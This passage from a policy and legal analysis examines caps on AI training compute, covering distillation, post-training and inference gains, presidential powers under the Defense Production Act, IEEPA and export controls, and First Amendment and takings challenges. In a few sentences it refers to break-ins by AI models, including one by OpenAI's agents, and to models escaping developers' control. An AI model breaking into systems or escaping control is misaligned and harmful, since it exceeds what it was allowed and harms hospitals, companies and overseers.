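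If they are right, much of what looks like steady invention came from using two ideas in ever larger training runs. A cap would stop that growth, though developers would keep the gains these ideas already give at the size of the cap. But their experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and the projection extends to 10^23. They also did not test post-training or better training data, and Epoch AI suspects that data explains a large part of recent progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) is less favourable to a cap. It argues that some advances help at any scale, and cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to the frontier despite limits on its developer's hardware.

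### Ability that a narrow count misses

GPT-5 shows how much post-training can weaken the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI estimates that teaching models to reason let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and get the same results. OpenAI used these techniques on a smaller model to make GPT-5, which scored 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, probably with less training compute. At the average slope they found between compute and capability, gaining that much from compute alone would have taken about 28 times the compute used for GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pre-training would have used 10^27 operations if it had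 followed the trend of earlier GPT models.

Compute still matters. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI chose a smaller model because it lacked the time and data to apply the new post-training to one as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch expected the next flagship to use more compute again, and GPT-6 Astra probably does. But a single new idea raised capability as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so a fixed legal cap would have become that much weaker within about a year.

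A finished model can also do better by working longer on each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it did not. A limit on training has no effect on this. Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, favours a regime built around a cap, but he accepts in *The Closing Window* that governments might have to monitor inference if longer reasoning made models dangerous. He adds that if such reasoning took a large cluster, the government would already be monitoring that cluster under his plan. But some harmful uses cost little. MIRI cites research in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

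Distillation lets a developer pass on the results of a large training run to another model without repeating the run. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the training compute. Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations before a cap of 10^25 took effect. It could then use that model's answers to train a smaller one with 9 × 10^24 operations. If the law counted only the smaller run, this would be legal, even though the smaller model might have most of the abilities the cap is meant to prevent.

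Distillation can't take developers much beyond the best model they have to copy, though. The fast rates that MIRI found are for developers catching up with a leading model, when they can train on its outputs and see what is possible. If nobody trained above the cap, there would be no new leader to copy. Smaller training runs would quickly become able to reproduce abilities that models had before the law, perhaps at MIRI's rates, but new abilities would probably arrive more slowly. A cap is therefore better at delaying abilities that no model has yet than at removing those that some models already have, provided foreign developers do not supply new models to copy.

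Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a personal computer were less than a year behind the frontier. A cap that took effect now would do little to contain the abilities that models already have in 2026, because later models trained under the cap would probably match them within a few years.

### Harmless large models and dangerous small ones

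A cap also blocks models that pose no particular danger. A model that only forecasts the weather could not plan a cyberattack or help design a virus, but a company might want to train one with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold of the Sanders-Casar pause. Even among general language models, high compute does not guarantee high ability. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the compute of GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform the best models of other companies.

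Mertens and colleagues found large differences in compute efficiency even between models from the same company. After they adjusted for release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A model trained inefficiently with 10^25 operations might therefore score no higher than one trained efficiently with 2.4 × 10^23. A cap between those two amounts would forbid the first model and allow the second, even if they were equally capable.

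Small models can also be dangerous if their developers train them for one purpose. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compared two models at picking out objects in images, a skill with military uses such as targeting. A specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while a general Google model with 3 billion scored 73.4. A compute cap would never affect models this small. This is a fair objection to using compute as a general measure of danger. It has less force against supporters of a cap who mainly fear systems highly capable in many fields at once, because narrow models from 2024 are poor evidence that such systems can be small.

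Neither a reporting threshold nor a cap does anything about a dangerous model that is too small to reach it. But covering a harmless large model is much worse under a cap, because nobody may build the model and test it.

### Counting more and lowering the number

One response to these problems is to count post-training and distillation toward the total, as Aguirre's rules do. A developer could not then escape the cap by moving work out of pre-training or distilling a larger model. This deals well with distillation and heavy use of reinforcement learning, but less well with post-training methods that need few operations. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. A model that used 9 × 10^24 operations in pre-training would still be under 10^25 after such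 an improvement.

Another reply is to lower the cap as methods improve, which would work if lawmakers knew how fast to lower it. In the table above, the cap needed after two years ranges from 1.1 × 10^24 at the slowest rate of improvement to 2.8 × 10^21 at the fastest, a 400-fold difference. If Congress wrote the slowest rate into the statute and methods actually improved 16-fold a year, developers could exceed the original capability limit within months. Choosing the fastest rate would ban far more than Congress intended if the actual improvement was only threefold a year.

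Lowering the cap also restricts people who were never near the frontier. With a cap of 2.8 × 10^23 operations, 28 A100s running at full speed would reach the limit in a year, and many universities have at least that many. With a cap of 2.8 × 10^21, a single A100 would reach it in about fifteen weeks. Barnett accepts that a cap would have to fall as methods improve, and that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

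One reason to raise a threshold is to spare models that prove harmless. Another, which Heim and Koessler give, is that cheaper chips may bring small firms under a rule that Congress wrote for large ones. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the Secretary would have only rough estimates to use when adjusting the threshold each year.

### Whether a cap would slow the search for better methods

Supporters can also reply that finding efficiency gains takes compute. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, so limiting compute might slow the progress that makes the cap less effective.

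The most direct evidence suggests that a limit on training compute would still allow many of the algorithmic improvements that make models more capable. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, 250,000 times less than 10^25. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no training, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or under a limit of eight H100 chips.

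Barnett counted only the compute reported in the papers, which excluded failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and work that companies kept secret. He also left out post-training. His figures therefore understate how much compute the research used, though researchers with little compute would probably use it more carefully. The compute behind each improvement was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and he projected that the typical amount for improvements that need training runs would reach 10^24 by 2028. That would equal the limit in the MIRI draft and be a tenth of the limit in the Sanders-Casar pause.

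Barnett's test was also stricter than most proposed caps, because it limited the total operations a research team could use. Most proposed caps limit the size of each training run but not the number of runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Under a cap of 10^25 operations per run, it could continue all experiments below that size and run more of them on the chips it no longer needed for larger runs.

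A better argument for the cap is that some ideas fail at scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A cap would prevent developers from testing ideas above the limit. But a developer bound by the cap only needs methods that work below it, and can test those at the scale where it will use them.

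AI systems that do research could make a compute cap less effective at limiting capability. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and its two models give opposite answers. In the basic model it can, so a large number of automated researchers could keep finding better methods without more chips. The other model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, so extra labour achieves very little without extra compute. Even the second result gives only limited support for a cap, because a cap stops the largest runs from growing and so removes the reason for experiments to need more compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on compute as mixed.

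Barnett concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. The MIRI draft openly includes such restrictions. Restricting research would be much more intrusive than limiting training runs, and compliance would be harder to check, since a new method can begin as an idea in one person's head. Barnett proposes tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, but acknowledges that this would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

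## Whether the President could impose a cap without Congress

Aguirre's plan begins with the executive branch telling companies to stop their largest training runs, before Congress passes any law. A President can sign an order in a day, so this would be much faster than a statute. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has claimed that the government "could already require US companies to pace frontier AI development today".

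The present administration opposes limits on training compute, but a later President might declare that advanced AI endangers national security and forbid anyone in the United States to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The President's own constitutional powers probably wouldn't authorise such an order. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, because no statute authorised the seizure and his command of the armed forces did not extend to running domestic industry. A ban on training in private data centres would meet the same objection, so the President would need a statute that authorises it. The three most likely ones are the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Export Control Reform Act.

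### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could get the goods it needed for the Korean War. Section 705 lets the President require information from any person, including companies, when he considers it necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). President Biden used this power in a 2023 order that made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations.

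A reporting rule fits section 705 fairly well, since the government can't plan for defence without knowing what industry can build. But a duty to report does not stop a training run, and the penalties for failing to report are weak, with a maximum fine of $10,000.

Section 101 gives the President more control. He can require companies to accept defence contracts and perform them ahead of other work, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary for national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. AI chips are materials and data centres are facilities, so a President might try to use this power to allocate no chips to training runs above 10^26 operations.

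The Defense Production Act can support some bans. In October 1950 officials used it to forbid new buildings for recreation and entertainment, to save steel and other scarce materials for the military. A reader who replied to the AI Futures Project was therefore a little too strong in arguing that section 101 exists to make factories produce more, and that using it to make data centres do less would reverse its purpose. But a compute cap would not save resources as the 1950 ban did, because a developer could replace one run of 2 × 10^26 operations with two runs just under 10^26 and use almost the same amount of chip time.

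If the government really needed the chips for defence work, it could slow a training run by allocating some of them to that work. A developer with 100,000 A100s at top speed would finish 2 × 10^26 operations in ten and a half weeks. If defence work took half the chips, the run would take twenty-one weeks, but the developer could still finish it. Allocation controls only who uses the chips at a given time, so it would not cap the total number of operations in a run.

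The Act also requires the President to make two findings before controlling the civilian market in this way: that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the normal supply. A President who wants a cap because large models are dangerous would have trouble making these findings honestly, because he objects to what companies are building with the chips, whether or not the military has enough.

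The Act once gave the President wider powers over the civilian economy, but Congress let those over wages, labour disputes, and consumer and property loans expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Restricting loans was a way to hold back civilian activity in general, which is closer to what a cap would do. A court would probably be reluctant to find a similar power in a section about supplies.

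Sections 101 and 705 are also temporary. Neither is among the few provisions that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as permanent. Both lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025. A law that President Trump signed on 2 September 2026 extended them to 11 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). They expire on that date unless Congress renews them. The annual defence bill carried an extension in 2025, but The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes this year's bill as uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

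Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, so it is unlikely to lapse permanently. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew it until 2031 but allow the President to use the priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0. A President who had already declared an emergency over AI could still use those powers, but the bill adds no power to cap training.

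### Emergency powers over foreign threats

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the main legal basis for American economic sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He may then regulate or prohibit many dealings in property, including its use, if a foreign country or foreign national has some interest in it.

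Presidents have used IEEPA for AI when a foreign party was involved. Biden cited it in his 2023 order telling the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. Treasury rules of 2024 barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The government could probably go further and prohibit Chinese companies from renting American chips for training runs above 10^26 operations, since both the threat and the customer would be foreign.

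The imagined order has a much weaker foreign connection. It would stop an American company from training its own model on its own chips in Texas. If the President fears that the model will escape the company's control, the threat comes from within the United States. He could instead cite the risk that foreign spies will steal the model, but that risk would justify stricter security more easily than a ban on training.

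IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", which include publications, films and artworks in any format. The President may not use the law to regulate their import or export, directly or indirectly. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers the parameters of an AI model. A ban on exporting large models, or on importing training text, might therefore fail. A ban on training inside the United States would not restrict imports or exports, so it would avoid the exemption but also have little to do with foreign commerce.

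In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had placed on most imports under IEEPA. Six Justices concluded in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the statute's power to "regulate … importation" does not include the power to tax imports. The ruling does not decide whether the President could ban training, because a cap is not a tax and IEEPA expressly lets him "prevent or prohibit" certain dealings.

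The ruling still makes a ban harder to defend. According to the official summary of the part that all six Justices in the majority joined, each of IEEPA's powers is a way to sanction foreign actors or to control domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce. Banning a company from training a model in the United States for American customers would do neither. A company that sells its model abroad does engage in foreign commerce, but the ban would also apply to companies that don't, and it would prohibit the training itself, which happens before any sale.

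### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and technology that leave the country. It also lets the government control what Americans do anywhere in the world to support certain dangerous activities, such as making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Even under the rule, a developer could train such a model in the United States and use it there without a licence.

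The Act refers to activities connected with specific weapons, and a general-purpose model has thousands of other uses. That makes it hard to argue that training a very capable model amounts to supporting biological weapons just because the model could help people make them. If a possible harmful use were enough, the government could ban chemistry textbooks under the same power.

The rules for foreign employees are a more promising route. Under export-control law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department could classify the methods behind runs above 10^26 as controlled technology and refuse to license their release to foreign staff. AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so this could delay large projects considerably. But it would not be a cap, because companies could continue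 the runs with citizens and permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover. It would also most affect the companies that employ the most foreign researchers, whatever the size of their models.

### Major questions and the end of deference

A President's lawyers could find some support in each statute, for instance in the word "allocate" in the Defense Production Act or "prohibit" in IEEPA. When it is unclear whether a broad word covers an unusual new power, courts may apply the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive branch to have clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic or political significance.

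The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had set emission limits for existing power plants so low that utilities would have had to generate less electricity from coal and more from gas and renewables. The agency relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction". Those words could describe such a plan, but the agency had previously used the power mainly to make individual plants run more cleanly. The Court held that Congress had not clearly given the agency power to decide how much of the nation's electricity should come from coal. It pointed to the size of the decision, the novelty of the agency's reading and Congress's repeated refusal to pass a similar programme.

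The imagined order looks weak on each of these points. It would limit what a very large industry can build. No President has used the Defense Production Act or IEEPA to limit how large a computation an American company may perform. Congress has received bills on this subject, including S. 2938 and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and has passed none of them. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Court has never defined "vast" significance, but an order that halted training at several of the country's most valuable companies would very likely qualify.

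King, Farah and Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, note that only three Justices used the major questions doctrine in the tariff case. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for himself, Gorsuch and Barrett that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that he thought courts should be sceptical when a President cites an emergency to take over a power that belongs to Congress. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson rejected the tariffs by reading the statute in the ordinary way and saw no need for the doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that this leaves the doctrine more tenuous than before.

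A weaker doctrine would help the President only if the ordinary meaning of the statute supported a cap. Kagan's group ruled against the tariffs without relying on the doctrine, and could just as easily say that allocating chips is different from limiting the size of a computation. The government would therefore have to persuade two groups of Justices who read statutes differently but may well agree that this one does not authorize a cap.

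In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also overruled *Chevron*, which for forty years had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, even if they would have read it differently. Judges may still learn from an agency's expertise, but they must now decide for themselves what the statute means. Suppose the Commerce Department issued a rule to carry out the cap and interpreted "allocate" to include a limit on operations per run. Before 2024, its lawyers would have had to show only that this reading was reasonable. Now they would have to show that it is the best one, which is much harder.

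Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so in plain words. If a statute told a Secretary to set a limit each year, courts would respect the Secretary's choice within the bounds Congress had set. None of the existing statutes does this for training compute, so the President has no such express discretion to rely on.

### The best case for an emergency order

An order would be easier to defend after a serious incident. Suppose foreign hackers steal an American model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and use it to shut down hospitals. The President declares an emergency under IEEPA and suspends new training runs above 10^26 operations for ninety days while the companies improve their security. He supports the order with classified evidence that the hackers have infiltrated several laboratories and are waiting to steal the next models.

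The President's lawyers could argue that the threat is now plainly foreign. IEEPA lets him prohibit the "use" of property in which a foreign national has "any interest", and courts have read that phrase broadly, as when the government froze the assets of American charities it accused of funding terrorism. Some data centres have foreign investors or lenders, who arguably have such an interest. The tariff ruling concerned taxation, a power the Constitution gives specifically to Congress, whereas this order would raise no revenue. Courts also usually defer to the President on the facts of a security threat. Three Justices dissented in the tariff case, so he might need to win over only two more. One of the dissenters, Justice Kavanaugh, had written in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

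I would give this order a real chance of surviving for its ninety days, at least for data centres with a clear foreign interest.

Even then, most of the order's legal support would come from the theft and the foreign investors, and a company could escape it by moving its runs to data centres with no foreign owner or lender. A permanent cap at 10^26 would lose most of this support because it would apply even where no foreigner had any interest in the property, and would continue after the companies had fixed their security.

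Mark and Scher (2025) similarly conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law, although they allow that emergency powers might cover a true emergency. They say this even though they have reason to hope that the President already has the power, since they support government approval for dangerous models and Scher co-wrote the MIRI draft with its cap of 10^24.

### Requests, contracts and orders

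How lawful and effective Aguirre's instruction to stop runs above 10^27 operations would be depends on what happens to a company that refuses.

If nothing happens to a company that refuses, the President's instruction is only a request, and he needs no statute to make one. Companies might agree because they share his worry or want his goodwill, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law. The Defense Production Act is more useful here than it is for a ban, because it lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. This part of the Act does not expire. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes how the administration invoked it in 2026 to let arms makers work together on shortages. An agreement to hold back training would be a new use, and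 the President would have to explain how it served national defence. Any company could also leave the agreement, which would give the others a strong reason to follow.

The government could instead put a condition in its contracts. Like any customer, it can decline to buy models trained with more than 10^27 operations, but the developer could still train them for other customers. To work as a cap, the condition would have to exclude any company that trains such a model for any customer. Federal procurement law lets the President set policies that make government purchasing economical and efficient. In 1979 an appeals court let President Carter deny large contracts to companies that broke his wage and price guidelines, because lower prices would save the government money. More recently, several appeals courts ruled against President Biden's requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated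 against Covid-19. A compute condition would be hard to justify as a saving, since it would stop the government from buying from the companies with the most capable models. A company that earned little from federal contracts could also give them up rather than comply.

Violating a binding order would carry fines or prison, so the order would need one of the statutes above. The time needed to issue the rule is not the main obstacle, because the Defense Production Act generally requires only thirty days for comments, and agencies can issue export-control rules without first publishing a draft and answering comments. The AI Futures Project's critic expected the rule to take one to two years because agencies must normally take both steps.

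An unlawful order could also have effects before the courts stopped it. Trump's tariffs lasted about a year, and the government collected more than $200 billion from importers before the Supreme Court ruled, according to The Regulatory Review. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs, but the government kept collecting them during its appeals. A training ban might not last as long, because judges are more willing to suspend an order at once when the harm is impossible to repair. A company overtaken by a foreign competitor during a ban couldn't get the lost months back, while tariffs can be refunded. The government would reply that a catastrophe is impossible to repair too, so the result might depend on how much evidence of danger it could show the first judge.

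## Whether the Constitution would allow a cap passed by Congress

Suppose Congress forbids by statute the training of any AI model with 10^25 operations or more. The major questions doctrine would probably defeat a presidential order imposing this cap, but it would not block the statute, because Congress would have made the decision itself. Companies would have to argue that the Constitution forbids the law. A free-speech challenge would have the best chance of stopping it, though probably not a good one. Claims for lost property could cost the government money but would leave the cap in force. Challenges over delegation and vagueness would depend mostly on how Congress wrote the law, and a challenge to Congress's power over commerce would almost certainly fail.

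### Whether training a model is speech

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so lawyers would start with three appeals-court cases about code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that his source code, the version that people write and read, was expression, and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a government ban on expression before it occurs). The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

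In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but told judges to consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court treated the program as speech, but held that Congress had targeted its ability to unlock films and not any idea it conveyed.

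All three cases were about showing code to other people. Under a cap, anyone could still write, publish and teach a program that could train a model with 10^27 operations, but nobody could run it for that many operations.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's weights (its trained parameters), because nobody discusses trillions of individual numbers. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads, and say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect it in *Bernstein*. That overstates the ruling, since the panel expressly left open whether object code is protected. Their argument about weights is still reasonable without the comparison to *Bernstein*.

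| What a law might restrict | Mark and Scher's view | Effect of a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Outside the First Amendment | Direct: limits how long they may work on one model |
| Training algorithms | Probably protected | None on writing or publishing them |
| Model weights | Probably not protected | Some weights never come to exist |
| Model outputs | Probably protected as the user's speech | Users keep existing and smaller models but lose larger ones |
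| Research papers | Protected, most clearly in universities | None, unless the law also restricts research |

A cap directly restricts only hardware, which has the weakest claim to First Amendment protection. But courts also look at indirect effects, because a government can suppress speech by restricting what people need to produce it. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large papers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983. Developers could argue that they need compute just as newspapers need paper and ink, and that a cap would also fall on a few large companies. They could add that they choose a model's training data and shape its answers, much as an editor chooses and shapes articles, and that users have a right to receive those answers.

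The government would reply that Minnesota had singled out the press, whereas a cap would cover a weather model as much as a chatbot. It would add that a developer could still express any opinion through a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations. That reply is strong but incomplete, because the cap would single out AI training while letting a physicist run the same number of operations on the same chips to simulate a star.

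### The test a court would probably apply

Because of that doubt, a judge might assume that the First Amendment applies and ask whether the law survives anyway. The usual test for rules on conduct comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under a law against destroying the cards. Such a law is valid if:

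1. Congress has the power to pass it.
2. It furthers an important government interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. It restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

In practice, the fourth condition is less strict than it sounds. The government must avoid restricting substantially more speech than necessary, but it does not have to choose the mildest rule that would work.

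The most useful recent precedent is the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had banned distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The app had 170 million American users, and both sides accepted that no sale could happen in time. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It found the law neutral toward what people said on the app because its purpose was to keep users' personal data from China. It then upheld the law under a test much like *O'Brien*'s.

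Two parts of that opinion would help the government defend a cap. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, and the Court answered that judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", particularly on national security. Congress did not have to wait for China to misuse the data, so it could also act on a reasonable forecast that larger models will be dangerous. TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules, but the Court said their existence did not make the law invalid.

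The government could cite recent events as well as forecasts. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cites the recent break-ins by AI models and adds that people have used AI to create new viruses, which it presents as a step towards new biological weapons. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction. The break-ins fall far short of a catastrophe, but they would make it harder for a company to argue that the danger is imaginary.

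The Court stressed that its TikTok ruling was narrow, and it relied heavily on a foreign adversary's control of the app, whereas a cap would bind American companies. TikTok could keep operating if its owner sold it, but a developer under the Sanders-Casar pause could do nothing to earn permission for a larger run. Officials had also spent years negotiating with TikTok before Congress acted. The Court contrasted those talks with a state law that failed because the state had not considered milder measures that worked elsewhere. Companies would point to the duties in California, New York and the European Union and ask why Congress had not tried them first. The government could answer that nobody has shown those duties to be enough, and that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents happened while California's law was in force.

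Because compute is only loosely linked to capability, a cap would forbid some models that are weaker than others it allows. The companies would argue that this proves the cap restricts more than necessary. Judges accept some imprecision under this test, so that argument alone would probably not defeat the cap. It would be stronger against a permanent cap than against a pause of a year or two. It would also be stronger against the bill's ban on even small changes to existing models.

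A court would more likely than not uphold a temporary cap if Congress had held hearings, gathered evidence and explained why testing alone would not be enough.

The sponsors could weaken that case by justifying the law with the fear that a model will persuade or mislead voters. That fear concerns what a model says, whereas the fear that it will break into a hospital's computers concerns what it does. A law that rests on the content of speech must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government has to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Justice Gorsuch warned in the TikTok case that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The bill's proposed ban on systems able to deceive people is more vulnerable to this challenge than its compute threshold.

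A cap might survive strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack. Mark and Scher think a court would accept AI-assisted biological weapons as a similar danger, but might find loss of control over AI too abstract.

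### Prior restraint, and where research bans would fail

If training a model is itself speech, a cap bans that speech before it happens. Mark and Scher divide such bans into two kinds. A classic prior restraint forbids publication outright, and the government must show that publishing would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The government failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop *The New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. An administrative prior restraint is a licensing system. Courts accept one if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

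Mark and Scher conclude that, if the First Amendment covers AI development, a moratorium comes dangerously close to a classic prior restraint on speech, while requiring a licence for training or release is legally much safer. In that case, a cap would be harder to defend than licensing, although either can stop the same training run.

The companies' prior-restraint argument is weakest where it treats training as communication. The prior-restraint cases concern orders that forbid people to communicate something, and a training run communicates nothing until the developer releases the model or shows somebody its answers. A ban on release looks much more like censorship than a ban on training does. A statute that contained both would be safer if a court could strike down one and keep the other.

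A ban on research, like the one in the MIRI draft, would face the full force of First Amendment doctrine. The nearest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. The effects of a hydrogen bomb were well known, whereas a ban on publishing a more efficient training method would rest on more guesses: that somebody would use the method, that the resulting model would be dangerous, and that nobody could contain it. Courts would probably strike down a general ban on such research. Limits on chips would be much safer legally, but they become less effective as training methods improve.

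### Lost investment

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. Mark and Scher do not examine whether a cap would be a taking, but they note that developers who have already spent money on a model might be owed compensation.

Courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court ruled against the owner after considering how much the rule cost the owner, how far it upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action it was.

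Suppose a company spent $10 billion on a data centre to train models with 10^27 operations, and a cap of 10^25 reduces the data centre's value to $6 billion. The company could still use it to serve existing models, rent out the chips and train smaller models. Courts have ruled against owners who lost much more than 40% of their property's value. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that cut the value of one owner's land from $800,000 to $60,000.

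The company would say that it invested when no law limited training. The government would reply that proposals to regulate large runs have been public since at least 2023, and that a cap is a general safety rule that doesn't involve seizing anything. It could also cite a 1958 Supreme Court decision that the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines it had closed during the war. The War Production Board had ordered gold mines that it considered inessential to close in 1942, to free workers and equipment for other mines, and they stayed shut for nearly three years.

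The length of a pause could also affect whether it counts as a taking. *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) concerned a planning agency that stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared new rules, much as the Sanders-Casar bill would stop training while a department prepares its own. The landowners argued that losing all use of their land, even temporarily, was automatically a taking. The Court disagreed and held that such claims should be judged under the *Penn Central* factors, though it suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. A pause with no end date would therefore be harder to defend than one that expires after eighteen months. The case would apply more directly to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, because data centres, unlike training, are a use of land.

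The strongest claim for compensation would come from a company with a finished but unreleased model. If the company spent $500 million training a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and the pause began a week before launch, the pause would bar it from deploying, modifying or fine-tuning that model. The model could lose nearly all its value, because it would be out of date after waiting two years for permission. But the Court's rule that owners must be paid when a regulation destroys all of a property's value applies mainly to land. Owners of other goods have to expect that a new law may make those goods worthless. In 1920, for example, the Court upheld a wartime ban that stopped brewers from selling beer they had already made. The company's case would be stronger if officials physically took the model, although governments have long destroyed dangerous property, such as diseased trees, without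 paying the owners.

Even a successful claim would not end the cap, because the usual remedy is money. The company would seek it in the Court of Federal Claims, a special court for suits against the government. The government might owe billions of dollars. Congress could reduce that risk by exempting runs already under way or by setting an end date for the pause.

### Who may change the number

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not hand it over to an official. But Congress may let an official fill in the details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the official's choices. The Sanders-Casar bill would have a Secretary adjust its threshold each year, so companies could argue that the Secretary, not Congress, would decide what is a crime.

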